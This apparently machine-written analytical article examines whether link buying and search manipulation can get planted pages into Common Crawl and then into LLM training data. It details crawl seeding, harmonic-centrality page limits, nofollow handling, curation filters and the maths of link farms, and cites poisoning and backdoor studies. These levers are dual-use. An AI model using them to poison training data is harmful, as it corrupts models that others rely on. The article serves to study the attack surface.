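# Buying links and manipulating search engines to get pages into web crawls used for AI training

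## How a web page becomes training data

Companies and research groups train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text. The public web supplies more of that text than any other source, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Programs called crawlers fetch web pages automatically and follow links to find more. A crawl archive stores the fetched pages for others to download, and developers then cut the archive down to a training corpus. No editor checks who wrote a page or why. Someone who wants a future model to repeat a claim or recommend a product can therefore publish pages and hope they end up in the corpus. Whether spending money, especially on links from other websites, can improve the odds depends on how crawlers choose pages and what happens to those pages afterwards.

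### Common Crawl

The most important crawl archive for openly documented models belongs to Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007 that gives its data away. Common Crawl says it holds more than 300 billion pages and that over 10,000 research papers cite it. It publishes a new archive roughly every month. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest, which holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, fetched between 6 and 19 November. The pages come from 34.2 million registered domains (names such as example.com) and 41.2 million hosts (individual server names under a domain, such as blog.example.com). About 768 million of the page addresses, just over a third, were new to Common Crawl.

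The releases that Common Crawl lists on its blog for December 2025 to August 2026 range from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages, and many of those are new copies of pages it had already crawled. Its home page still advertises an outdated figure of three to five billion new pages a month.

Common Crawl has to leave out most of the pages it could fetch, which is why people would want to influence which ones it chooses. In the slide deck *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, calls the monthly releases "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl". At that time an average crawl captured 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses.

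### From publication to corpus

Suppose someone registers a new domain and publishes one page on it, a guide to repairing bicycle brakes. The guide's address first has to get onto the crawler's list. Nagel describes three sources for that list. Links sampled from the previous crawl gave about 4 billion addresses. Sitemaps, files in which websites list their own pages for crawlers, gave about another 4 billion. A one-day crawl outward from the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains added about 1.5 billion. The first and third sources can find the guide if another website links to it, which is called a backlink. Without a backlink, the guide can still get onto the list through a sitemap if the crawler reads that sitemap.

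Crawlers don't visit every page they discover. Common Crawl limits how many pages it fetches from each domain based on harmonic centrality, a score it computes from the links between sites. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, the file that states what crawlers may fetch from a website, and waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host. Nagel reports that a fetch list of 4 billion addresses yielded 3 billion pages. The other fetches failed because the server returned an error or a redirect, robots.txt disallowed the page, or the network or one of the crawler's machines broke down.

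If the fetch succeeds, Common Crawl stores the server's raw response in WARC format, but not the page's images or style sheets. It cuts off anything beyond a size limit, which has been 5 mebibytes since March 2025. It also publishes a plain-text version that removes the markup but keeps the menus and footers. The guide to bicycle brakes is now archived, and the stored copy remains even if the author deletes the guide from the site.

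Developers who build a corpus often go back to the raw version and extract the text themselves, using tools that remove navigation menus and other material outside the main content. The result may therefore lack text that a visitor sees in a browser. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the advertisers' text that automated ad systems insert into web pages reached the extracted text. An attacker who bought this advertising space to get text into a training corpus would have wasted the money, however many people saw the advertisement.

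Developers then curate the archive, filtering and deduplicating it to produce a training corpus. Most developers of commercial models keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on its open model of the same name, gives a count for almost every step. Olmo 3's developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases that ran up to the end of 2024.

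| Step in the preparation of Olmo 3's web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Documents in the 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

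The final mix holds about one document for every eighty at the start. That ratio understates a single page's chances, because the starting figure counts a page again each time Common Crawl captured it. If the brake guide appears unchanged in twenty releases, it counts as twenty of the 252.6 billion starting documents, and removing exact copies leaves at most one. The published counts do not show what share of distinct texts survived. Repeating a text helps little, because the step that removes near-copies is partly meant to catch the same text on many domains under different headers and footers.

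The developers made the last cut, from 9.7 to 3.15 billion, differently from the others. They sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality score, then chose how much of each group to include, repeating the better groups and thinning or dropping the worse ones. A page left out of one corpus may still get into another, because developers filter differently. In *Nemotron-CC*, which describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, Su, Kong and colleagues object that the filters behind two well-known earlier corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, discarded 90% of the data. They relied less on fixed rules so that they could keep more.

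The remaining text goes to the model as tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Olmo 3's main training stage used 5.9 trillion tokens.

### How much of a corpus is Common Crawl

Pages from Common Crawl make up 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues cite this figure and add that DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open corpora, consist entirely of Common Crawl pages. Common Crawl is therefore almost the only way to get a page into the training data of open models.

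The 97% is a share of documents, which vary widely in length. Dolma 3 also contains academic papers, which average more than 9,000 tokens by the counts in *Olmo 3*, compared with about 840 for web pages. Measured in tokens, Common Crawl makes up 87% of the available pool and 76.1% of the final training mix. Another 2.6% of the mix is mathematical pages that also come from Common Crawl but that the paper lists separately. In total, about four-fifths of the text used in the model's main training stage came through Common Crawl.

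OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own crawlers and do not publish their training data, so figures from Dolma 3 are evidence about their models only to the extent that their methods resemble those of open projects.

### Links and search rank

The idea of buying entry to a crawl comes from web search. Search engines treat a backlink as a sign that somebody found a page worth pointing to. Pages with many good backlinks tend to rank higher. Search-engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of raising a site's rank. Much of it is ordinary and permitted, such as writing clear page titles, maintaining a working sitemap or publishing content that others want to cite. Google's *site position in search faq* recommends unique content as the most effective way to attract links.

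Other methods break the search engines' rules. Google defines link spam as creating links primarily to manipulate search rankings, which includes buying or selling them for money, goods or services. Its rules also forbid keyword stuffing, which means repeating search terms until the text sounds unnatural. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) added three more prohibited practices. Expired domain abuse is taking over a lapsed domain to benefit from the reputation its former owner built. Scaled content abuse is mass-producing pages to raise their search rankings. Site reputation abuse is placing material on someone else's respected site to benefit from that site's ranking. "Search-engine manipulation" refers to all these practices.

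Google can penalize link buying and search manipulation only in its own results. A demoted site stays online with its links in place, and Common Crawl decides independently whether to fetch it.

Honest site owners have an interest in that decision too, and Common Crawl has appealed to them. A 2025 post on its blog argued that businesses now need their content in AI training data much as they once needed a good search rank. In 2026 it published a free guide for search specialists on how to "stay visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. Another post warned that many site owners block CCBot in robots.txt without knowing it. For those owners, the most useful step is to unblock it, which is free and involves no links.

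### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious samples into a model's training data to manipulate its behaviour. The attacker may want a narrow change, such as a preference for one company's products, or may want to make the model worse in general. Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker directly controls part of the training data, which a buyer of links does not.

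Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can use the web only as any visitor or developer can. This attacker does not know which pages the crawler will take and has no access to the training code, the data or the model. However, several developers publish their filtering tools, so the attacker can run a text through them before posting it and rewrite whatever fails. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines websites that deliberately feed bad text to crawlers, works within the same limit and considers only public addresses that any crawler can reach. A buyer of links also has a budget, and can register domains, pay for links and posts on other people's sites, and produce pages in bulk. This attacker still cannot control the crawler, the filters or the training run, and so can only change how likely the pages are to end up in the training data.

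Graf and colleagues write the probability that a planted text ends up in the final corpus, its inclusion probability, as a product:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The estimate is the product of three probabilities: that the attacker can put text on a given page, that the text then appears in the crawler's extracted output, and that it survives curation. If any one of them is very small, the product is small too. The researchers were considering comments on other people's websites and sampled pages that Common Crawl had already stored, so their estimates leave out the chance that the crawler visits a page at all.

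Attackers who own a website can publish whatever they like on it, but they can't be sure a crawler will visit, which Graf and colleagues could take for granted. Buying links can make a visit more likely, but it doesn't change the page's text, which is what most filters examine.

### Archived, kept, effective

Public discussion often fails to distinguish whether a page is in an archive, whether it survives curation and whether it changes a model. A journalist who finds a propaganda site in Common Crawl has shown that the crawler fetched it, but a blocklist or spam rule may have removed the site before any model trained on it. Laboratory work can also mislead. Souly and colleagues (2025), whose result Graf and colleagues build on, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. However, they put the documents into the training data themselves, so their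 experiment doesn't show how hard it is to get them there.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would enter the training data separately from how it would affect a model's behaviour. They estimated inclusion by simulating comments on stored pages and passing the results through Dolma 3's filters. They then measured the effect on behaviour by training small models on data with a known amount of planted text.

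### Training and retrieval

A page can also reach an AI assistant without being in its training data. Many assistants search the web while they answer and read some of the pages they find, a process called retrieval. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) covers attacks on these assistants. An attack can succeed only if the attacker's page is among the search results the model receives, so it depends on ordinary search optimisation. Search rank therefore directly affects whether the assistant reads a page, and a bought link that raises a page's rank can change the answer.

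Retrieval also takes effect sooner than training. A retrieved page can have an effect as soon as a search engine has indexed it, which may take only days. Training is slower. *Olmo 3* appeared late in 2025, but its web crawl stopped on 31 December 2024, so its Common Crawl data could not include a page first published in January 2025. The operator of an assistant can block a bad page from retrieval once somebody notices it, but if a model has already learned from the page, undoing the effect may require training the model again from the start.

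When a chatbot repeats a false claim from an obscure website, readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from training data or was retrieved from the web when the question was asked. If the website is only a few weeks old, retrieval is much more likely.

The two routes are easy to confuse in the research literature too. Zhao and colleagues write that attackers may use search-engine optimisation "to ensure that web crawlers retrieve manipulated content" and so influence the training data, but they support this with neither a citation nor an experiment. The claim is plausible for links, because Common Crawl's own score depends on them. It is much weaker for keyword stuffing, which targets how search engines rate relevance and doesn't change the links between sites.

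A site also doesn't need to be prominent to have pages in the archive. Visokay and colleagues sorted the domains in Common Crawl's link network into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site based on the sites that link to it. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all domains, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. These tiers supplied 70.5% of the archived pages with a reasonable amount of text in August 2026, although a typical small site had only between 9 and 28 such pages in a crawl. An attacker who wants a handful of pages archived may therefore have little need to buy links, but one who wants thousands from a single domain faces Common Crawl's per-site limits.

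## How Common Crawl chooses which pages to archive

Common Crawl sets a page limit for each registered domain, based on how other sites link to it, and then picks individual pages within that limit. Bought links could in principle affect both steps. Most of the procedure is public, because the organisation publishes its code and its engineer Sebastian Nagel has answered outsiders' questions about it for years.

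### Where the addresses came from, 2008 to 2017

A crawler needs a list of addresses to start from, known as seeds, and a way of ranking what it finds. Common Crawl has twice changed its approach to both. From 2008 to 2012, according to Nagel, it used an in-house crawler by Ahad Rana and computed PageRank on its own data. It published a release roughly once a year, after months of crawling. The three releases from this period hold 8.5 billion captures of 6.7 billion different addresses.

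In 2013 the search engine blekko began donating its rankings and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages to Common Crawl, which wanted them partly to avoid "webspam, porn, and the influence of excessive SEO". Common Crawl also switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, but used it for little more than downloading. Staff converted the donated addresses into a list of pages for Nutch to fetch and store. They did not use the links on those pages to choose pages for the next crawl. Anyone trying to influence the crawl in those years would therefore have had to influence blekko's rankings.

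The blekko donations ended in 2015. Other donors supplied up to 400 million addresses at a time until 2018, which Nagel describes as not enough to "feed" the crawler. Common Crawl therefore began to map the links itself. In *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*, Nagel (2017) announced a graph of 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links, built from the crawls of February to April 2017. The graph was meant to provide a ranked list of hosts from which the crawler could expand. Hosts were ranked by harmonic centrality, which is higher when a site can be reached from other sites through fewer links. Nagel considers this measure more robust against link spam than PageRank.

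The new method quickly widened the crawl. In June 2017, Common Crawl added almost 800 million new addresses, 500 million of which it found by following links from the home pages of highly ranked sites. It has used its own web graph to guide its crawls since then.

### How an address gets onto the list

Common Crawl builds each web graph from three consecutive crawls. It used to apply each graph to the next three crawls before replacing it. Lindahl (2023) announced in *Web graph for May-Oct-Nov-2023 released* that the graphs would overlap from then on so that ranks would update sooner. Common Crawl now publishes a new graph after every crawl, most recently for September to November 2026. A link that CCBot archives this month can therefore count towards a domain's rank within weeks.

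The graph also includes hosts that the crawler has not yet fetched but that a crawled page links to. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Jul/Aug/Sep 2020* (2020) calls these "dangling nodes". Foppiano (2026) counts 121.1 million domains in the graph for April to June 2026, 64% of them dangling. A single link from an archived page is therefore enough to put the new domain with the bicycle-brake guide in the graph and give it a rank, even before the crawler visits it.

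Next, Common Crawl collects addresses of individual pages from the three sources described earlier: links from the previous crawl, a short side crawl and sitemaps. The link sample includes at most about one in six of the addresses linked from the previous crawl's pages, according to Nagel's 2023 figures. The side crawl runs nine rounds of fetching pages and following their links. Common Crawl's posts from 2017 to 2019 describe earlier versions that went three to six links deep.

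Site owners write their own sitemaps, which makes them a seemingly easy way to get pages into the crawl, but Common Crawl's staff say that the crawler uses sitemaps selectively. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* states more broadly that the crawler uses "any Sitemap" that a site announces in its robots.txt file. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a mailing-list discussion started by Behrendt (2022), Greg Lindahl explained that the crawler samples sitemaps only for "important" domains. According to Nagel's slides, it always does so for top-ranking domains and sometimes for lower-ranking ones. Nagel told Behrendt that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawler covered more than 30 million.

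In 2018 the crawler also took sitemaps only from hosts it had visited in earlier crawls. If that still holds, a sitemap can help CCBot find more pages only on sites it has already visited, so the brake guide's domain would first need a link from somewhere else. Volunteers can supply one through Common Crawl's Web Languages project, which adds contributed links to the seeds. In 2025 Common Crawl asked native speakers to check the quality of the contributed links.

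CCBot can discover a page through an incidental link. A site owner writing in Search Engine Journal discovered that CCBot had found one of the site's articles through a link in a newsletter. Common Crawl had stored the page under a URL that included the newsletter software's tracking code.

### Ranking the candidates

The collected addresses go into a database that held 25 billion entries in 2023. Nagel told Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions* that the database is not public, although Common Crawl's published index covers most of the same information for pages that the crawler fetched. The database also lists addresses that the crawler never tried to fetch.

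Nagel gave his most detailed account of what happens next in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Chance plays a part when Common Crawl fills the database, because it combines a random factor with the ranking signals. The step from database to fetch list is deterministic. The software gives each address a score, which can be written as:

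score = page score + a × (days since last fetch) − b × (days since last seen) − penalty

Common Crawl calculates the page score by spreading the domain's harmonic centrality over its individual pages, either by counting the links to each page or by OPIC, a method that passes a page's score on to the pages it links to. A few pages score so high that the crawler fetches them in almost every crawl. The second term favours pages that have waited a long time, with a larger bonus for addresses the crawler has not seen before. The third term lowers an address's score more the longer it has been since the crawler last came across it. The penalty applies if the last visit found the page missing or unchanged. Nagel describes a and b only as small values.

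The software drops every address that scores below a threshold. It then sorts the rest by score, and once a domain or host reaches its limit, it skips that site's remaining addresses.

Because of the third term, a paid link has to stay up. If the seller removes the link and the address appears nowhere else, its score falls each month, and Common Crawl deletes addresses it has not observed for 13 months. The deletion affects only future crawls.

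The penalty for unchanged pages also makes it hard to tell from one release what Common Crawl holds. *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026) explains that the crawler estimates how often a page changes and revisits slow-changing pages less and less. The brake guide might appear in one release and be missing from the next ten. One appearance may be enough for an attacker, since developers such as those of Olmo 3 combine many releases. A researcher who searches only the latest release for planted pages will miss some.

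### Limits by rank

Allison (2024) asked in *URL seeds?* how the crawl was seeded "nowadays", and Nagel replied that it was a stratified sample, which divides a population into groups and takes a set number from each. Each registered domain is a group, and its harmonic centrality rank determines the size of its sample, regardless of what the pages contain.

Nagel's slides give the limits for 2022:

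| | Top domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between the two extremes, the limits follow what Nagel calls a "log distribution", though he doesn't give the exact curve. If it is a straight line on logarithmic scales, a domain ranked ten-millionth would have a limit of about 3,000 addresses and one ranked millionth about 11,000. Raising a domain from the bottom of the ranking to ten-millionth place would then triple its limit, but the limit would still be small compared with those of the top domains.

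The limits on hosts and subdomains also matter. A top domain with a single host is limited to 150,000 addresses, far fewer than 35 million. A domain at the bottom with six subdomains of 800 addresses each is limited to 1,000 addresses in total, not 4,800. Common Crawl introduced the subdomain limit after its crawler ran into a large cluster of link spam in 2017.

These numbers are all upper limits, and most domains get far fewer pages. Nagel's fetch list of 4 billion addresses covered 45 million domains, or about 89 addresses each. Giving each domain the lowest limit of 1,000 would have required 45 billion addresses. The November 2026 release averages about 64 pages per domain, and that average includes the largest domains. The site owner in Search Engine Journal had 97 pages in a sitemap, less than a tenth of the lowest 2022 limit, and found 42 of them in the July crawl. Some of the other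 55 may be in older releases, but a higher limit would not have helped a site this far below the existing ones.

Paying to raise a domain's limit is worthwhile only if the domain has more candidate pages than the limit allows. A better rank would help an attacker with a few dozen pages mainly by raising the pages' scores, which moves them up the list.

Common Crawl does not appear to have published newer limits. Nagel told Allison in October 2024 that the approach was unchanged apart from minor adjustments to weights and thresholds, so the ranking principle probably still applies, though the exact figures may have changed. The crawls have become smaller. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains, and Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion from 33.1 million. Common Crawl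 attributes such changes to the supply of seeds, the schedule for revisiting pages and operating problems. The number of new addresses has hardly changed, however, so they now make up a larger share of the archive. The October 2025 release had 747 million new addresses, slightly fewer than the November 2026 release.

### From the list to the archive

A page on the fetch list may still not be archived. According to Nagel's 2023 account, the crawler successfully fetched pages from only 35 million of the 45 million domains on its list.

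A site's robots.txt rules limit which of its outgoing links can lead the crawler to other pages because, as Nagel points out, the crawler can't find links on pages it may not fetch. His example is the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose default rules exclude comment threads and search results. A link in one of those comments would be visible to readers but wouldn't help the crawler discover the linked page. Some site owners now use commercial bot defences instead of robots.txt, and Common Crawl reports that these sometimes affect archive crawlers such as its own.

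However highly a site ranks, the crawler's politeness rules limit how many pages it can fetch from that site. The crawler works through its list in 100 batches over 14 days and waits five seconds between requests to the same host, so it can make at most about 242,000 requests to one host per crawl, not far above the 2022 limit of 150,000. A site can ask for a longer delay in robots.txt, and the crawler also slows down when a server returns errors. These limits matter little for a small site, because fetching 800 pages at five-second intervals takes just over an hour.

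Page size rarely matters either. In Nagel's table, average page sizes by top-level domain (.com, .de and so on) range from 63 to 176 kibibytes. The cut-off when he compiled the table was 1 mebibyte, several times larger than any of these averages, and the present cut-off is much higher.

Many sites send the browser a nearly empty page and JavaScript that fills in the text. That text would be missing from Common Crawl's copy of the server's response. Siteline's directory entry on Common Crawl states that CCBot does not render JavaScript. Siteline is a vendor, not an authority on the crawler, but its description fits Nagel's account of what the archive stores.

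Location and language also have some influence. The crawler runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia and asks servers for English pages first, so a site with several languages may return its English version. Nagel adds that sites hosted nearby have an advantage because they respond faster. In his measurements, an average page took about 0.9 seconds to fetch from a .us domain and nearly 2 seconds from a .vn (Vietnamese) one. He thinks English, which accounted for 46.6% of pages in 2022, may be over-represented for these reasons, but he doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

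The crawler shuffles the captured pages before writing them to files, so each file is roughly a random sample of the crawl. A developer who downloads a tenth of a release's files would get about a tenth of any large set of planted pages.

### Links marked "nofollow"

Website owners can add the attribute "nofollow" to a link to tell search engines that the link should not pass credit to its target. Comment systems often add it automatically, and many paid links carry it. Common Crawl's treatment of nofollow matters to link buyers because it could affect both whether the crawler uses a link to find a page and whether the link counts towards that page's rank.

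Common Crawl states in its FAQ that it currently honours nofollow for links on a site, and Nagel's slides list the attribute among the rules that the crawler respects. If the only link to the brake guide is nofollow, the crawler should not use it to find the guide.

The web graph, by contrast, seems to include nofollow links. Common Crawl publishes the program that extracts links for the graph, and it doesn't check for nofollow. It reads the target of each link and records that one host points to another. The resulting graphs contain no link attributes, according to Nagel (2022) in *Suggestion to build backlinks alongh with columnar index*. The program reads Common Crawl's metadata files rather than the web pages themselves, so nofollow links could still be missing if an earlier step had removed them. But in March 2026, replying to Carragher in *Computing weighted links for subgraphs of cc-webgraph*,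 Nagel wrote that these files "should include all links".

A nofollow link therefore very probably counts towards a domain's rank at Common Crawl, even though the crawler does not follow it. If so, a paid link that is worthless on Google could still raise the limit of the domain it points to. It could also add an unknown domain to the graph, and that domain's home page might then become a starting point for the side crawl. No one at Common Crawl appears to have confirmed this outright, and the FAQ partly suggests otherwise. In it, Common Crawl promises that if it ever ignored nofollow, it would never associate the discovered link with the page it came from. A graph that includes nofollow links makes that association between hosts, though not between pages.

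Nagel told Carragher that the graph counts images, videos and other embedded files as links, along with ordinary links that a reader can click. The program also records redirects. Nagel (2018) announced that the graph would include links from a site's robots.txt file to a sitemap on another host, which added 2.5 million links.

The program records at most one link from one host to another, however many pages contain it, so a link in the footer of 10,000 pages on one host counts the same as a link on one page. Common Crawl then merges hosts into their registered domains to make the domain-level graph, which supplies the ranks for the limits. A buyer who wants more links to count therefore needs links from more domains.

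### How often the same domains come back

Common Crawl repeats its selection every month, so a domain that misses one crawl may appear in the next. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) estimates how regularly domains return, using 51 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2025. All three authors work for the Common Crawl Foundation.

Their starting point is an urn that holds every domain the crawler might visit. Each crawl draws a fraction c of the urn at random, which they call coverage. Between crawls a fraction α of the domains survives and new ones replace the rest. The expected share of one crawl's domains that reappear t crawls later is then:

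g(t) = c × α^t

The same two numbers also predict how fast the total of different domains grows as crawls accumulate. When Paris and colleagues fitted the model to each set of observations separately, the overlap between crawls suggested long-lived domains, while the growth in the total suggested rapid turnover. No single pair of values could describe both, so domains differ too much for one urn to model.

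They then split the urn into a core and a shell. The model assumes that core domains never disappear and that every crawl includes them. Shell domains come and go. With κ for the core's share of the urn, and c and α now describing only the shell, the formula becomes:

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

The overlap between two crawls never falls below κ, the core's share of the domain pool, however far apart the crawls are. Both sets of observations gave a κ of about 0.4, so roughly two-fifths of the domains in Common Crawl's pool behave as if they were permanent. The paper puts coverage at about 0.78. If that figure describes the shell, meaning the domains outside the core, then core domains make up about 46% of the domains in any one crawl. That is more than their share of the pool because the crawler never misses them.

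A newly registered domain would start in the shell. But once it is in the pool and remains there, it has only about a 5% chance of being missed twice in a row, given coverage of 0.78. Waiting a month or two might therefore help a small site as much as buying more links.

That estimate is probably too generous for the most obscure sites. The two sets of observations still gave different figures for the shell's coverage after the split, and Paris and colleagues take this as a sign that the shell is uneven, with some domains returning much more reliably than others. The pool also consists of domains that Common Crawl already considers eligible, so the figures don't cover sites that nobody links to. A domain counts as present if the crawler captured any page from it, so an operator with 500 planted pages might see the domain return every month with a different handful of them.

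Paris and colleagues describe the core as the well-linked part of the web that any reasonable crawling policy would keep. They leave a breakdown of the results by rank to later work, so their data can't show whether extra links would move a domain from the shell into the core. They expect changes in Common Crawl's own settings, such as its limits and rank thresholds, to affect mainly the shell, where most sites built for planting text would be.

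## How links move a site's rank, and how far link farms get

Common Crawl sets a domain's page limit by its rank in harmonic centrality, so a bought link can raise the limit only if it raises that rank. Common Crawl also computes PageRank, the link score Google's founders devised for their search engine. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes a public tool that charts both scores for the top 1,000 domains. The two scores respond very differently to a link farm, a group of sites that exists mainly to link to chosen targets.

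### How the two scores work

PageRank models a reader who moves around the web at random. With probability c, the reader follows one of the links on the current site. Otherwise the reader jumps to any site at all. A site's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there:

p(x) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ p(y)/out(y)

N is the number of sites. The sum runs over every site y that links to x, and out(y) is the number of sites that y links to. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. A site that nobody links to still gets the first term, which comes from the random jumps.

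Harmonic centrality depends on distance instead. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it as:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y,x)

The sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y,x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site with no path to x adds nothing. Suppose a cycling club links to the brake guide's site and a local newspaper links to the club. If no other links lead to these three sites, the guide's site has an H of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Its own links to other sites don't change its H.

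PageRank divides a site's influence among all the sites it links to, so a directory that lists a million sites passes each of them less than a millionth of its PageRank. Under harmonic centrality, each listed site gets the same credit for being one step from the directory, however many other sites the directory lists.

### A farm against one good link

This idealised example uses round numbers and assumes a graph of N = 100 million domains, roughly the size of Common Crawl's, and a damping factor of 0.85. A new site with no incoming links starts with a PageRank of 0.15/N and an H of 0.

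Suppose its owner sets up 10,000 farm sites that have no incoming links either, each with a single outgoing link to the target. Every farm site passes on 85% of its own minimal PageRank, so the target's score becomes:

p = (0.15/N) × (1 + 0.85 × 10,000) = 8,501 × (0.15/N)

The farm has multiplied the target's PageRank by about 8,500. It has added only 10,000 to H, one point for each farm site.

If the owner instead gets a single link from a hub that most sites can reach in about three steps, those sites can reach the target in four, and each adds a quarter of a point to H. With 100 million sites, H comes to about 25 million, so a farm would need around 25 million domains to match that one link.

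The link farm raises the target's PageRank more than a link from the hub does. If the hub held 1% of all PageRank and linked to 100,000 domains, its link would raise the target's score only about 58-fold.

A farm can raise its target's PageRank further by arranging its links better. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) found the arrangement that gives the target the highest score. Every farm page links only to the target, and the target links only back to the farm, so the score circulates within the farm instead of flowing to other sites. Two operators can gain more by linking their targets to each other and removing the targets' links back to their farms. The second and third rows below show the results of applying their formulas to the example.

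| Links to the target | PageRank, as a multiple of an unlinked site's | H |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 farm sites | 8,501 | 10,000 |
| The same farm, with the target linking back | 30,634 | 10,000 |
| Two such farms whose targets link only to each other | 56,673 | 15,001 |
| One link from the hub | about 58 | about 25 million |

Harmonic centrality is therefore much harder to raise with a link farm than with a link from a well-connected site. For someone trying to influence Common Crawl, one such link is more useful than thousands from sites that nobody else links to.

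The figure of 25 million is a high estimate. *The Graph Structure in the Web* (Meusel, Vigna and colleagues, 2015) measured distances among 43 million domains from Common Crawl's 2012 crawl. The average shortest path had 4.27 links, so three steps to a hub is plausible, but only 42% of pairs had any path between them. Common Crawl has never fetched 64% of the domains in its spring 2026 graph, so their outgoing links are unknown and they can't add to any domain's H. If only the other 36 million domains in the example could reach the hub, its link would be worth 9 million points, still 900 times as much as the farm.

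The linking site doesn't have to be famous. Under the same generous assumptions, a link from an average site, which is 4.27 steps from the others instead of the hub's three, would give the target about 19 million points, three-quarters of what the hub gives. Connected sites have similar scores because few of them are more than a handful of steps apart.

Common Crawl uses a site's rank rather than its score, so the effect of farm links depends on how many domains they move the site past. Measurements by Meusel and colleagues imply an average harmonic centrality of about 4.5 million in the 2012 graph, and 10,000 farm links would add roughly 0.2% to that. If 40 million domains had scores spread evenly over a range of ten million points, an extra 10,000 points would move a site past 40,000 of them, for example from place 10,000,000 to place 9,960,000, which would hardly change its page limit.

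Exact ties are an exception. *Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures* (Boldi, Luongo and Vigna, 2018) proves that a new link lifts a site above every site it was tied with in harmonic centrality, and never lets a lower-ranked site catch up. Many obscure sites probably tie because their only link comes from the same directory or platform. One more link from anywhere would lift one of these sites above the rest. But in 2022 all domains below rank 64 million had the same page limit, so a site would not have gained any pages by overtaking others in that range.

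The example favours the farm by assuming that Common Crawl finds all its sites. A link counts only after Common Crawl has archived a page that contains it, and the crawler is unlikely to find 10,000 sites that nobody links to. Common Crawl depends on links and sitemaps to find pages, whereas search engines usually crawl every domain in the registrars' databases, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina. If the target links back to the farm sites, a crawler that finds the target can find them too.

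### Is harmonic centrality more robust against spam?

Nagel claims that harmonic centrality is more robust against link spam than PageRank, citing a 2013 talk by Paolo Boldi. According to Search Engine Journal, the talk compared the two measures on the Hollywood graph, a network of film actors linked by the films they appeared in together. Harmonic centrality was better at identifying the leading actors, but none of those links were made to deceive a crawler, so the result is little evidence of how either measure handles link spam.

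*Axioms for Centrality* is the usual reference for the measure. It tests eleven measures against three requirements:

- **Size.** Take a group in which every site links to every other, and a separate ring in which each site links only to the next. Members of either group should score higher than members of the other once their own group is large enough.
- **Density.** Join a ring to an equally large, fully linked group by one pair of links. The site at the densely linked end of the connection should score higher than the site at the other end.
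- **Score monotonicity.** A new link to a site should always raise that site's score.

Harmonic centrality is the only one of the eleven measures that meets all three requirements. PageRank fails the size requirement. None of the three concerns spam, and two are hard to reconcile with the claim, because any score that meets the third must rise with every bought link, and the size requirement rewards large groups of sites, including spam sites. In an isolated group of 10,000 spam sites that all link to one another, every member has a harmonic centrality of 9,999, while its PageRank is no higher than the average site's. A harmonic centrality of 9,999 is still tiny compared with the millions that ordinary connected sites have, so the group doesn't rank high.

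Boldi and Vigna also tested the measures on search results, using 149 queries on a collection of 25 million web documents. They scored the top ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect. Harmonic centrality did best among the established measures with 0.144, against 0.109 for the best version of PageRank. When they removed links between pages on the same host, PageRank scored slightly higher, 0.135 to 0.129. The second test is closer to Common Crawl's practice, because Common Crawl's graphs contain only links between hosts or domains. Boldi and Vigna warn that the confidence intervals largely overlap, so neither result is firm. A method that used only the text scored much higher, at 0.584.

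In Search Engine Journal's *Harmonic Centrality vs. PageRank*, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a former vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs and the only expert who addresses spam directly, offers an opinion: "I guess Harmonic centrality is more robust". He reasons that influence fades exponentially with distance in PageRank but as one divided by the distance in harmonic centrality, so long paths count for more. At the distances found between domains, however, harmonic centrality fades faster. After four steps it leaves 25% of a contribution, while damping alone leaves 52% in PageRank. A simpler explanation for the robustness is that no site can add more than one point to another site's harmonic centrality score, so a farm can never supply more points than it has domains, while the connected web supplies millions.

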